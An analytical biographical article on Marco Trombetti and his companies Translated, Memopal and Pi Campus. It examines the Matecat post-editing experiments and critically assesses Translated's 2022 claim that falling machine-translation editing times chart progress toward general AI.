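# Marco Trombetti: his career at Translated and Pi Campus, and his claims about AI and translation

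## Career and companies: Translated, Memopal, Pi Campus and Pi School

Marco Trombetti (born 1976) is an Italian computer scientist, entrepreneur and investor. He is chief executive of Translated, a Rome company that sells professional translation and builds its own translation software. He founded it in 1999 with his wife, the linguist Isabelle Andrieu. They later set up the venture firm Pi Campus with Gianluca Granero.

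People outside the translation trade mostly know Trombetti for an argument he made in 2022. He said that translators need less and less time to correct machine translations, and that the steadiness of this decline shows how fast the field is moving towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. *Marco Trombetti*, an interview in the trade magazine MultiLingual, introduced the work as measuring the approach of the singularity, with the reservation "at least when it comes to MT" (machine translation). Trombetti's company sells the kind of software his argument concerns and collected the data behind it, so his career matters for judging the claim.

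Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text by software, without a human translator. A translation memory is a database of past translations that software searches for sentences similar to the one being translated. Professional translators usually use both in a computer-assisted translation (CAT) tool, an editor that shows the source text one segment at a time, generally a sentence, beside a suggested translation. The suggestion can come from the memory if it contains a similar sentence, or from MT if it doesn't. The translator then accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Checking and correcting machine translations is called post-editing.

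### From a student network to Translated

According to FinSMEs, a news site on startup finance, Trombetti was still at high school when he wrote a program that recognised music tracks. At university he launched WebChatWorld, a social network meant to bring visitors to Translated, which was just starting. FinSMEs also mentions an exclusive partnership with DoubleClick, the online advertising company that Google later bought. Zonebourse's *Marco Trombetti*, a profile on a financial-data site, dates his undergraduate degree from Rome's Tor Vergata university to 2001, which would make him a student when Translated opened.

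Trombetti had met Andrieu while studying in France. She had a degree in languages and foreign trade from Grenoble, and an internship at a translation agency had taken her to China as an industrialist's interpreter. She told Cameron Rasmusson, in *A Conversation with Isabelle Andrieu*, that the couple thought of an online translation service on a trip to Nepal and bought the company's domain name for $100 when they returned. Trombetti told Stracquadanio, in *Marco Trombetti on blending AI with human expertise in translations*, that the starting investment was $100 in total and that he did not know at the time that venture capital was an option.

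Andrieu has stayed in the business. Imminent's *Trustees*, a page from Translated's research centre, lists her as chairwoman and a specialist in localization operations, which means running large jobs that adapt a client's text to many markets. She told Rasmusson that she is mainly responsible for helping the team develop. She also links the company's software to her years as a translator. She wanted its translators to have the best CAT tool available, and the company ended up building one, Matecat.

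### How Translated works as a business

When Translated started, customers could wait days for a quote, and some translators still sent in handwritten work. Translated took orders online and immediately gave a price and a fixed delivery date, which Andrieu says no other online platform had done. Freelancers do the translating, while the salaried staff are project managers, AI researchers and people who look after customers.

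Choosing a freelancer is hard because no project manager can know hundreds of thousands of translators personally, so Translated uses a ranking system called T-Rank. In Pulse 2.0's *Translated*, a 2026 interview, Trombetti said that T-Rank matches each project to the best translator in the network using more than 30 factors, including subject expertise and past performance. Large clients reach the service through a platform called TranslationOS, which combines T-Rank with the company's own MT systems, ModernMT and Lara. Trombetti argues that most competitors buy their AI from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. Building its own AI lets Translated tune the software to particular jobs and keep clients' confidential data within the company.

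Translated's contract with Airbnb, its showpiece client, covers everything on the company's website and app, including text written by users, in 62 languages. It followed four years of joint work, during which 1,500 professionals delivered a million words in 32 languages within three months. Trombetti calls it the largest translation contract in history. Andrieu cites a more cautious outside opinion from Renato Beninatto, founder of the research firm Nimdzi Insights, who told *Fortune* that it could be the largest private deal the industry had signed, measured by words and languages.

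Profits paid for most of the growth. Trombetti told Stracquadanio that the company reinvested its earnings from the first day, and in 2026 he still described it to Pulse 2.0 as founder-led and "largely self-funded". But a European Union research grant of about €2.7 million funded Matecat, and by October 2015 the European Commission had added €3 million for its successor systems. That month, Trombetti told FinSMEs that he expected to raise private money for Matecat early in 2016, on the way to a business worth a billion. The outside investor named in Translated's own history, *We believe in humans*, is the private-equity firm Ardian, whose partnership with the company dates from 2021. Andrieu said the company let investors in because it would have taken too long to reach its technical goal alone. Google had shown interest in buying Translated in 2007, and Trombetti now says he was wrong to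 keep details of those talks from his staff.

Figures for the company's size vary by source and date, and most of them probably come from the company itself. That is likely true even of the official profile from May 2026 by Cavalieri del Lavoro (2026), the federation of holders of an Italian state honour. The oldest figures in the table come from *TRANSLATED SRL*, a directory entry from GALA, the industry's trade association.

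| Date | Source | Clients | Languages | Staff and translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2019 | GALA | 131,615 | 150 | – |
| About 2022 | Rasmusson | over 234,330 | 194 | – |
| May 2026 | Cavalieri del Lavoro | over 400,000 | 237 | 170 employees |
| Second half of 2026 | Pulse 2.0 | over 500,000 | over 200 | over 400,000 translators |
| Undated | Translated | – | – | over 230 staff, over 500,000 professionals |

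The figures show fairly clear growth. GALA's entry also has output doubling, from 180,000 translations in 2015 to 360,000 in 2018. But the two client counts from 2026, published only months apart, differ by 100,000, so neither can be taken as an audited number. Translated advertises about 10,000 expert translators and copywriters to enterprise clients, "from a network of" half a million, so the larger number appears to be how many people are registered rather than the size of the workforce.

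### Memopal

Trombetti and Granero founded Memopal, Trombetti's second company, in Rome in 2007 to back up customers' files online and synchronise them between devices. According to FinSMEs (2016), Memopal ran on ordinary, cheap hardware and compressed its data by exploiting similarities between different users' files. It sold its storage directly and through partners such as the Turkish operator Türk Telekom, and by 2016 it had more than 700,000 active users in 75 countries.

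Memopal never became large. In 2015 it had revenue of €819,000, net profit of €67,000, seven employees and three consultants, according to the buyer's press release in StorageNewsletter's *Mobile Security Software Solutions Company Defenx PLC Acquired Memopal* (2016). A year earlier, FinSMEs had presented the company as a lost chance to compete with Dropbox and blamed Italy's lack of a technology culture. That explanation is convenient for a founder and hard to test, but it shaped Trombetti's next project, Pi Campus, which was his attempt to build that culture.

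Defenx, a mobile-security company listed on London's AIM market, bought 95.2% of Memopal in August 2016. The sellers were Pi Campus, Translated, a firm called Thesis Impianti and 14 private investors. FinSMEs put the deal at €2.3 million in cash and stock, but the press release gives a price of at most €1.78 million. Of that, €0.44 million was cash, payable in instalments over up to two years, and about €0.95 million was Defenx shares. The last €0.38 million, also in shares, depended on the enlarged group's 2017 earnings. Defenx also took on €0.56 million that Memopal owed to some of the sellers, and FinSMEs seems to have added this debt to the price.

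### Pi Campus and Pi School

Pi Campus grew out of shared office space. According to the firm's own early description, preserved in the investment database KANDO, Translated and Memopal worked in the basement of a villa in Rome alongside a few other startups until 2013, when Memopal moved to a nearby villa and reserved desks there for newcomers. FinSMEs (2015) reported that by October 2015 Pi Campus had turned five luxury villas in the city's Eur district into offices, with young companies such as Filo, WineOWine and Wanderio as tenants.

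The founders put about €1 million of Translated's profits into Pi Campus, and a startup that had already been through an accelerator programme could get between €25,000 and €100,000 and six months of free space. In the same month, Pi Campus joined the investor network of Invitalia Ventures to invest alongside its fund, Italia Venture I. In *Marco Trombetti*, a self-portrait for *MultiLingual*, Trombetti names Paul Graham as the inspiration. Graham co-founded Y Combinator, a Californian programme that gives very young companies small sums and a lot of advice.

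According to the firm's later account of itself, which the database Parsers VC reproduces, Pi Campus began as Translated's investment arm, investing the profits that Trombetti, Andrieu and Granero had made in earlier businesses. It became a venture capital firm once things "started growing very fast". This account does not mention the villas. Pi Campus invests in Europe and the United States, mostly in AI, and sets no exit date in advance. The sums have also risen. Waveup's fund profile, *Pi Campus*, gives a range of €50,000 to €500,000 for stakes of 1% to 10%.

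Sources disagree on when Pi Campus was founded. Parsers VC gives 2007, and ONE's *Pi Campus*, an entry in a Spanish government startup database, gives December 2007. Zonebourse gives 2010 in its list of Trombetti's companies but 2007 in its description of the firm, and lists him as chief executive from December 2010. Its dates are not very reliable, since it also says he founded Translated in 1990, when he was about 14. The founders may count from 2007, when Memopal opened and they began investing together, with the legal company following in 2010. This is a guess, and only the entry in the Italian company register would settle it.

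Counts of the portfolio vary too. An undated speaker biography, Fondazione Menarini's *Marco Trombetti*, credits Pi Campus with 44 startups in five years. The firm's own text on Parsers VC gives 49 investments and five successful exits, but the database's list below it has 55. ONE's breakdown by country adds up to 66, including 25 each in Italy and the United States and eight in the United Kingdom. Enterprise software is ONE's largest category with 20, followed by transport with nine and health with eight. This is a wide range for a firm that describes itself as investing mostly in AI, though many of these companies apply AI to other industries.

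It is easier to document which companies Pi Campus backed than how those investments turned out. KANDO lists Oberlo, whose app connected Shopify merchants with suppliers who ship directly to customers, as an investment that ended in a sale to another company. Allelica, a genetics startup, raised $1.75 million in 2021, including a second investment from Pi Campus. Parsers VC records total funding of $20 million for Hubble Network and $7.8 million for the Australian company Strong Compute, both of which Pi Campus backed in May 2022. These sums show that other investors were willing to put in money, but they don't yet show any returns. Other holdings include InSilicoTrials, which simulates tests of new medicines, and Hyris, which makes a DNA testing platform. Waveup also lists the aircraft developer Boom Supersonic.

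Trombetti co-founded Pi School with Jamshid Alamuti in 2017. It trains AI specialists by giving them a real problem from an outside organisation and a mentor to work with. Its *Artificial Intelligence Programme* has published code from projects such as one that forecasts air pollution from European Space Agency satellite data and another, for the National Observatory of Athens, that tries to make a neural network's wildfire forecasts explainable. Translated, the parent business, says that many of its employees learned their trade at the school or in startups that Pi Campus had funded. Trombetti set out his lessons for founders in *The New Prince* (2018), a book of essays, and is a non-executive director of DigiTouch, a listed Italian company.

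### Analyst rankings and honours

In 2022 the International Data Corporation (IDC), a market-research firm, placed Translated among the leaders in its worldwide assessment of machine translation software vendors. *MultiLingual* reported that Translated ranked ahead of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. IDC assessed the vendors' strategies as well as their products' capabilities, so the ranking reflects the business as much as the quality of its translations. Trombetti told the magazine that he did not know which factor had decided the result, but he guessed that it was adaptation, the software's ability to learn from a correction without retraining.

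The research firm Gartner put ModernMT on its 2019 "Cool Vendors" list for speech and natural language. It later named Translated as a representative vendor in a market guide to AI translation services, which gives examples of suppliers without ranking them. In 2022 CSA Research, which specialises in the language industry, called the company's system "the most advanced implementation of adaptive MT". The *Financial Times* included Translated among Europe's fastest-growing companies in 2017. The company says that in 2015 the European Commission recognised Matecat as one of the best AI research projects of the previous seven years. Trombetti described this more exactly at the time, saying that Matecat was one of 14 EU-funded projects selected for the final of the Commission's Innovation Radar Prize.

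Translated leads DVPS, a €29 million EU project in which 20 organisations are developing AI that learns from vision and sensors as well as language. MultiLingual magazine's news page *Marco Trombetti* announced him as a participant in a September 2025 meeting to advise Pope Leo XIV on AI.

On 28 May 2026 President Sergio Mattarella named Trombetti a Cavaliere del Lavoro (Knight of Labour), one of 25 that year. Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's main business daily, listed him under information technology for the Lazio region. Translated (2026) called the title Italy's highest honour for merit in labour, business and the economy. It dates from 1901 and has 633 living holders. The award recognises building a company, and the selection process does not test translation quality. Candidates must have been personally responsible for running a business for at least twenty years, contributed substantially to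 economic and social growth and to innovation, and have a clean civil and moral record.

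## Field tests with translators: Matecat and adaptive machine translation

Matecat, the CAT tool that grew out of Andrieu's wish for better software, began as a research project funded by the European Union from November 2011 to October 2014. Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, led the project, and its partners were the University of Edinburgh, the Université du Maine in Le Mans and Translated. The three research institutions developed the translation engines. Translated, the only company in the group, built the tool around them and supplied real jobs from its customers as test material.

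Trombetti's later argument about general AI relies on a measure used in the Matecat project and on records from the tool the project built. The project also ran several experiments with professional translators, which were better controlled than any data Translated has since collected from its daily business.

### How Matecat measures a translator's work

Matecat runs in a web browser and logs the editing. *The MateCat Tool* (Federico, Bertoldi and colleagues, 2014) explains that the software stores the suggestion and the translator's final version in the background, and updates the segment's editing time whenever the translator opens or closes it. The total therefore includes return visits to a difficult sentence and any pauses the translator takes with the segment open.

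The partners released the code under an open-source licence, and Translated moved all its work to the tool. By November 2014, more than 3,000 professionals had used it to translate over 50 million words, according to MateCat (2014). Translated later used the same logging to collect the two billion edits on which Trombetti based his 2022 argument.

One of the project's two measures was time to edit (TTE), the time a translator spends on a segment divided by the number of source words in it, in seconds per word. Researchers often report speed in words per hour instead. Dividing 3,600 by that speed gives the TTE, so 1,800 words an hour is a TTE of 2 seconds per word.

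Post-edit effort is roughly the share of a suggested translation that the translator changes. The project counted the words the translator inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, and divided that count by the sentence's length. Three changes in a 15-word sentence give an effort of 20%. Post-edit effort does not always match the time spent editing. A translator might spend half a minute checking a legal term and then leave it unchanged, which adds a lot of time but no post-edit effort.

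### The 2012 test

Before the new tool was ready, the project needed a baseline from existing software. Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti reported this baseline in 2012 in *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation*. Twelve professionals worked at their usual desks in SDL Trados Studio, a popular commercial CAT tool. Some translated from English to German and others to Italian. The legal texts came from a European call for tender, and the information technology (IT) texts from an unpublished software manual.

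Each translator did the first half of the documents with suggestions only from a translation memory. For the second half, the researchers added Google Translate. The software scored every machine translation at 85%, so a suggestion from the memory came first only if its match with the new sentence scored higher than 85%.

The timing data needed a lot of cleaning. The software recorded only when a translator opened and saved a segment, so the times overlapped if someone opened a second segment before saving the first. The researchers removed these cases, along with exact matches from the memory. They also dropped segments that took less than 0.5 seconds per word, which translators had probably saved by accident, and those that took more than 30 seconds per word, which probably included a break. These exclusions removed about 30% of the words and left 92,658.

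All 12 translators worked faster with MT. They saved between 4% and 52% of their time, with a mean of 27%, and for ten of them the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level. The average saving was only 15% for German IT texts but 45% for Italian legal ones. Slower translators gained the most. Post-edit effort fell even more sharply:

| Texts | Effort with memory only | Effort with memory and MT |
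|---|---|---|
| German, legal | 80.7% | 36.7% |
| German, IT | 80.9% | 35.9% |
| Italian, legal | 75.0% | 16.2% |
| Italian, IT | 78.6% | 20.2% |

In the Italian legal texts, effort fell by more than three quarters while time fell by less than half. Better MT can eliminate the typing, but translators still have to read the source and the suggestion and decide whether they agree, which is likely why time fell less.

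The researchers also fitted a straight line to the editing times of segments of different lengths. The estimated time for a segment of *x* words is 5.615*x* + 3.586 seconds without MT and 3.571*x* + 4.024 seconds with it. The first number in each formula is the time each extra word adds, and the second is the fixed time per segment for actions such as moving the mouse to the right place. A 20-word sentence would take about 116 seconds without MT and about 75 seconds with it, a 35% reduction that lowers TTE from 5.8 to 3.8 seconds per word.

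The main weakness of this test is that the half without MT always came first, so the translators already knew the subject and its vocabulary when they started the half with MT. The two halves also contained different text. Since the translators were only producing drafts, which nobody then checked for quality, some accepted suggestions that others would have polished. Federico and colleagues acknowledged this last problem and planned quality checks for later tests. MT very probably did help, given how much less the translators had to change, but practice and lower standards could account for part of the 27%.

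### Three field tests of better MT

The project's own field tests made a harder comparison, between one MT system and a better one rather than between MT and no MT. MateCat's *Project Final Report* describes three main rounds, one for each year, usually with four professional translators for each language and type of text. To limit the effect of breaks and accidental clicks, the researchers left out the fastest 5% and slowest 5% of edits when they calculated speed.

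Bertoldi, Cettolo and colleagues released the texts that customers' rights did not cover in *Evaluation Benchmarks* (2014). These texts include an EU decision on protecting classified information, about 13,900 words in English, which was the legal text in most of the released tests. Outsiders can therefore examine what the translators received and what they changed, at least for the legal material.

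In the first round, translators worked for one day with a standard engine and the next with one that the researchers had adapted to the job. In the Italian tests, time to edit (TTE) improved by 11.2% on IT texts and 22.3% on legal ones, and effort improved by 6.5% and 10.8%.

The English to German test failed. Every translator changed more than 41% of the suggested text, and average effort rose on the second day. The project team concluded that translators were mostly ignoring the suggestions and starting from scratch because the German output was too poor to be worth correcting, and it replaced German with French in the later rounds. Yet all the German translators got faster on the second day, including the half who showed no benefit from the improved engine. Practice or an easier document can evidently raise speed without help from MT.

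The second round partly addressed this problem by using both engines on the same second-day documents. On the legal texts, five of six translators worked faster with the improved engine, and all but one had less to correct. Their effort fell by 6% to 13%. The results for IT texts were weaker, especially in French.

The researchers changed the design again for the third round. Each translator edited the same document twice, a month apart, first with ordinary "static" MT and then with adaptive MT, which learns from each correction immediately. Overall speed rose from 1,891 to 2,298 words per hour, so TTE fell from 1.90 to 1.57 seconds per word. The project reported a gain of 21.5%, which is the increase in speed. The time saved, which is the measure behind the 27% from 2012, was 17.7%. Effort fell from 28.6% to 24.7%.

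The translators all worked on the same text twice, first with static MT and a month later with adaptive MT. This removed the risk that one document would be easier than the other, but having already worked out the difficult terms could have helped them the second time. The researchers considered a month long enough for translators to forget the details, and a warm-up session helped them get used to the tool again. If half the translators had started with adaptive MT, the researchers could have separated the effect of the software from the effect of having seen the text before.

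An extra experiment with a TED talk suggests that this matters. Translators had to change slightly more of the adaptive engine's suggestions than of the static engine's (effort was 3% worse), but they worked 16% faster. MateCat took this to mean that the adaptive suggestions were easier to fix, but it could equally mean that the translators remembered the talk. In the official tasks, both effort and time fell, which is harder to attribute to memory, so adaptation probably accounts for part of the 17.7%, though the data can't show how much.

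The best support for adaptive MT comes from a later paper by members of the same team. In *On the Evaluation of Adaptive Machine Translation for Human Post-Editing*, Bentivogli, Bertoldi and colleagues (2016) reported on 16 professionals translating legal and IT texts into Italian and French. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between individual translators and texts, they found that adaptive MT reduced effort by up to 10.6%. Reviewers preferred the adaptive engine's raw suggestions but saw no significant difference between the finished texts, so the translators had not saved work by accepting worse results. Sixteen translators would fit four for each language and type of text, as in the third field test, so the paper may be a closer analysis of that experiment rather than a report on a second one.

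### How adaptive MT uses a correction

Matecat's engines were statistical. They used a large table of short phrases and their possible translations, which software had collected from existing translations. To translate a sentence, they put together the combination of phrases with the best overall score. Developers normally have to rebuild the table to teach such an engine anything new. The project first made it possible to update the engines nightly, then found ways for them to learn from each sentence as soon as the translator finished it.

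Suppose a software manual mentions a disk drive, and the engine translates "drive" into Italian as *guida*, which means driving or a guide. The translator changes it to *unità*. The adaptive engine then goes through these steps:

1. It matches the words of the English sentence to those of the corrected Italian one, and so pairs "drive" with *unità*.
2. It extracts short phrase pairs, of up to four words each, and stores them in a small extra table called a cache. It leaves out phrases made up only of words like "of" and "the", because these made later translations worse. It also stores the whole sentence pair, as a translation memory would.
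3. When the next segment arrives, it searches the large table and the cache together, and gives phrases from the cache a bonus. The more recent the correction, the larger the bonus.

The first step is difficult when a word is new to the engine, because the engine's earlier data doesn't show which word in the other language it corresponds to. In *Online adaptation to post-edits for phrase-based statistical machine translation*, Bertoldi, Simianer and colleagues (2014) used a search that covers as much of both sentences as possible with phrases the engine already has. If this leaves one gap in each sentence, the two gaps are probably translations of each other.

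The project also tried adjusting how the engine ranks its candidate translations. Each candidate has a list of features *f*, such as the phrase pairs it uses, and each feature has a weight *w*. If the top-ranked candidate differs from the translator's version, the new weights are *w* + *f*(translator's version) − *f*(top-ranked candidate). This raises the weights of features in the translator's version and lowers those of features in the top-ranked candidate.

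A neural system has no phrase table, and its knowledge is spread across millions of numerical weights. ModernMT, the project that followed Matecat, therefore handled corrections differently. *The ModernMT Project* (Bertoldi, Caroselli and Federico, 2018) describes a system that combines a general-purpose network with a memory that stores users' translations as they work. For each new sentence, the system looks up the most similar examples in the memory, adjusts the network to them, and then translates. This takes a fraction of a second.

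So the correction to "drive" goes into the memory and affects the translation when a similar sentence comes up. Another customer, with a different memory, can get a different translation of the same word. This was the commercial attraction, because a translation company may have thousands of clients with their own preferred terms and can't afford to train and maintain a separate engine for each.

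### When ModernMT began, and the claim about the transformer

Sources give dates from 2012 to 2018 for ModernMT. The earliest is that of Matecat, the project in which the partners developed adaptive MT before ModernMT existed. ModernMT was an EU project that ran from 2015 to 2017. Translated led it, with FBK, Edinburgh and the industry association TAUS as partners. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it aimed to create a commercial service that would combine translation memory and MT in one product and need no separate training for each subject.

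The first version of ModernMT was statistical. Slator, a language-industry news site, reported that the partners released it in beta at the end of 2016. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the team began 2017 believing that statistical MT could still compete in technical translation. By the middle of the year, they had concluded from the evidence that it could not, and they replaced most of the system's core. Before the year ended, they released the neural software and put 14 engines, covering seven language pairs in both directions, into production through Matecat. They presented the neural version at a conference in 2018.

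FBK had meanwhile set up a company, MMT Srl, for the technology, and Translated invested in it. On 12 May 2022 Translated announced that it had bought out the other founders and the employees. It is now moving customers to a newer system, Lara, and ModernMT's programming interface is guaranteed to work only until 31 December 2026.

Trombetti's biography on the ai-PULSE site states that, through Translated, he "introduced adaptive machine translation" and delivered "the first commercial application of the transformer", the neural network design that Google researchers published in June 2017 and that today's large language models use. The claim about adaptive machine translation credits one partner for joint work, since FBK led Matecat and the research institutions developed its engines. Translated built the tool and put adaptive MT to work in a business. ModernMT's *The Evolution of AI Translation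 Technology* makes the narrower claim that Translated was first to use adaptive MT in production, which fits the history better.

The claim about the transformer is possible but unproven. ModernMT's public code page confirms that the software uses a transformer, but not when it began to. The EU record of 2017 describes the new engines only as neural. If they were transformers from the start, Translated had them in commercial use within about six months of Google's paper, which would be very early. But Google and other companies could have done the same without announcing it. Settling the matter would require a dated release from Translated showing that customers were using transformer engines, and a comparison with its competitors' dates.

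### What editing time can measure

Other research supports the idea that translators correct machine translation faster when its quality is higher. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) had professional English–Spanish translators edit output from systems of different quality. They rated the systems with BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Each extra point reduced editing time by 0.16 seconds per word, or about 3–4%. Koehn had also worked on Matecat, so the study wasn't fully independent.

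A larger study in 2021, with more than 30 professionals, found a much weaker connection between MT quality and speed. Translating from scratch was not significantly slower than post-editing. Tamchyna, one of the researchers, told Slator in *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* that the exact effect of MT quality on speed was hard to make out, and that random variation in the recorded times might have hidden it. Tamchyna suggested that larger studies might average out the noise, which favours the huge production records that Trombetti later used.

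More data would not make times from different settings comparable, though. Translators using MT took about 3.8 seconds per word on a 20-word sentence in the 2012 test, while those using the static engine in Matecat's third field test averaged 1.9. The tool, texts, translators and filtering had all changed, so the difference doesn't show that MT became twice as good in two years. Field tests are useful for comparing two systems under the same conditions, and Matecat's tests provide fairly good evidence of this kind for adaptive MT.

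The Matecat figures don't measure the distance between machine and human translation. The translators corrected only machine output, so nobody knows whether 1.57 seconds per word was close to the time needed to check a good human translation. Finding out would require giving the same translators both kinds of text, without telling them which was which, and then checking the quality of their corrected versions.

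## Production records: time to edit and the claim about general AI

The data behind Trombetti's best-known claim came from Translated's everyday jobs rather than from an experiment. He previewed the data in Orlando in September 2022, at the conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas (AMTA). AMTA's proceedings, *The 15th Conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas* (2022), list him as keynote speaker of the track for users and providers of machine translation, but contain no paper by him. In December, Translated published its own account, *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*. Its accompanying press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*, presented the work as the first measurement of its kind.

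### The 2022 figures and the projection

Translated had records of more than two billion corrections that translators made to machine translations in Matecat. The company counts 136,000 translators, while Warner's *MultiLingual* article *The Great Gap* gives 126,000. Translated used these records to calculate the average time to edit (TTE). TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), which draws on an interview with Trombetti, puts it at about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022. The average depends heavily on the sample, since translators using adaptive MT had already reached 1.57 seconds in Matecat's 2014 field test.

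A translation that needs no correction should take an editor about 1 second per word to read and accept. Trombetti calls the point at which machine translation reaches this level the language singularity.

The projection extends a fall of 1.5 seconds in seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, the remaining second would take 4.7 years, until about 2027. Rounding the two averages slightly differently moves the date by a year. The press release gave the time as "about six years" from December 2022. Warner reads the crossing point on the company's chart as about 2028, and Silvio Gulizia, Translated's head of content, told the magazine it could be 2027 or 2029.

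The decline can't stay linear for long, though, because TTE would reach zero in 2031. If reading alone takes 1 second per word, the average has to flatten at some point. The time above 1 second fell from 2.5 seconds in 2015 to 1 second in 2022. If it shrinks by the same proportion every year, it will be about 0.5 seconds in 2027, for a TTE of 1.5, and MT will keep getting closer to the benchmark without reaching it. In 2018, about halfway through the period, this curve and the straight line are less than 0.2 seconds apart. Seven years of fairly straight data are therefore weak evidence of what happens near the benchmark.

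### Why the line was straight

Translated hypothesizes that each step towards human quality needs exponentially more resources than the last, and that resources have grown exponentially too. If every step needs ten times the resources of the previous one, and resources multiply tenfold at regular intervals, the steps also arrive at regular intervals. The company cites computing power that doubles every two years, a volume of translated words that grows by 6.2% a year, and a 44-fold improvement in the efficiency of training algorithms between 2012 and 2019.

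An independent experiment supports the general trend. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 large language models or with no AI. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators took 12.3% less time and graders gave their work higher marks.

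The size of the fall in editing time is harder to explain. Translated's figures for computing power and algorithms multiply to a roughly 500-fold increase over seven years, or 2.7 tenfold increases. At Merali's average rate, that would cut editing time by about a third, but Translated's records show a 43% cut. The faster half of Merali's translators saved only 4.9% per tenfold increase, or about 13% in total, and they may be the closer match because Translated describes its own translators as the highest-performing in the world. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that something besides computing power and algorithms contributed, perhaps adaptation to corrections or a change in the texts and translators.

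The engine also changed, from Google's statistical MT in 2015 and 2016 to Google's neural MT and then, from 2018, to ModernMT, which almost all the translators came to prefer. Translated expected a sudden drop with each new type of engine and was surprised not to find one. It thinks translators switched at different times, which spread out the effect. The line therefore tracks the MT that these translators chose to use, and part of the fall may come from replacing a general engine with one that learns from its users.

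### Which sentences counted

Translated selected the sentences carefully, and most of its rules affect the average:

| Rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as target languages | Lowers it, because MT has the most data for these |
| No sentences with a translation-memory match | Raises it, because familiar text drops out |
| No jobs for large customers | Raises it, because their customised engines do much better |
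| No conversions between variants, such as British to American English | Probably raises it |
| No unedited sentences | Raises it, increasingly as MT improves |
| No sentences above 10 seconds per word | Lowers it, probably most in the early years |

The company also used only completed jobs of high quality, which reduces the risk that careless work looks like better MT.

Dropping unedited sentences can hide progress altogether. In an invented example with 100 sentences of equal length, 20 machine translations in the first year are correct and take 1 second per word to check, 40 have small mistakes and take 2 seconds, and 40 have serious mistakes and take 4. By the second year, a better engine no longer makes the small mistakes.

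| Invented example | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences | 20 | 60 |
| Sentences that need editing | 80 | 40 |
| Average for all sentences | 2.6 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Average for edited sentences only | 3.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The translators save time, but the filtered average rises by a third because only the hard sentences remain. The filter may well have made Translated's progress look slower than it was. The company says it needed the rule to compare different years, and that unedited sentences give no information about TTE. But they do, because a translator still spends time checking them.

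The filter also makes the 1-second benchmark an unfair test of MT, because the benchmark is for text that needs no edits and the average covers only text that someone edited. Even a small correction takes time on top of the reading, so the average could stay above 1 second however good MT becomes.

The company also does not define the benchmark consistently. Its report compares MT with a colleague's translation that needs no editing, while the press release compares it with correcting a colleague's work. ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a longer article on the company's MT blog, refers to colleagues' work that "may or may not require editing". These could take quite different amounts of time. By Translated's count, a text still contains about 10 errors per thousand words (EPT) after a top translator has corrected it.

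Translated published the trend as a chart but didn't release the editing records. It doesn't say how many sentences each filter removed, or how the mix of languages, subjects and translators changed over time. Translated says that the time spent on perfect translations stayed stable, which suggests that improvements to Matecat had little effect, and that the error rate of the finished work hardly changed. These are sensible checks, but it gives no yearly figures for either. Customers' texts may be confidential, but yearly averages with and without the filters would settle most of these questions.

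### What independent studies of editing time found

*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021), which found only a weak link between MT quality and editing speed, also compared MT with human translation. Fifteen professionals corrected Czech versions of English texts from 13 MT systems, mixed with an existing human translation shown the same way in the editor. Correcting the human version took 3.17 seconds per word. The machine versions took 4.1 to 8.3 seconds, and translating from scratch took 6. MT was slower to correct than human work, as Trombetti assumes, but correcting the human work took three times as long as his benchmark.

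In a second stage, reviewers checked the corrected texts, and the researchers mixed in some uncorrected ones. Raw output from one MT system took 3.96 seconds per word to review, and the raw human translation took 5.31. This system had already passed the singularity as Translated's press release defines it. Yet the reviewers marked its errors as more severe, averaging 0.83 per sentence against 0.59 for the human version, so equal editing time evidently doesn't guarantee equal quality. The study had only 99 segments, and the same system's output had been among the slowest to correct in the first stage, so chance could explain much of this. Zouhar and colleagues published all their data and warned that the choice of filter strongly affected the times.

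*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) is the closest independent counterpart to Translated's records. It analyses 90 million words from the translation company TranslateMedia. In the middle half of jobs, professionals revised human translations at 0.9 to 3.0 seconds per word (3,870 to 1,200 words an hour), so one second is realistic, but at the fast end. Post-editing took 2.5 to 6.8 seconds per word.

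Terribile also found that post-editing from English into Polish was 18% faster on average than ordinary translation, but only because of a few extremely fast jobs. In the other 89% of jobs, post-editing was slower. The data do support Trombetti's preference for measuring time rather than counting edits, since the amount of editing was only moderately related to speed. Researchers still use both measures. *Time Is Effort* (2025) applies editing time to tools that correct grammar, while *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) estimates effort from the edits made in a real translation project.

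The main difficulty is that editing times vary with the translator and the text. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 42 professionals, some recruited by Translated, as they corrected Italian and Dutch machine translations. A statistical model that included the identity of each translator and segment explained 93% of the variation in editing times, compared with 41% without those identities. Averaging over two billion edits will remove random differences of this kind, but it won't remove the effect of a gradual change in who does the work or what they translate. Improvements to T-Rank, the company's ranking system, could have caused such a change.

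### Is MT nearing professional quality?

Trombetti argues that MT is nearing professional quality in some languages, that it predicts what comes next in AI, and that human-level translation is close to AGI. The production records mainly bear on the first claim. They make it very likely that translators in six major languages needed much less time to edit MT in 2022 than in 2015. They are weaker evidence that MT was close to professional quality. In 2022, Translated still counted about 50 errors per thousand words in raw MT, compared with 10 after a top translator's corrections.

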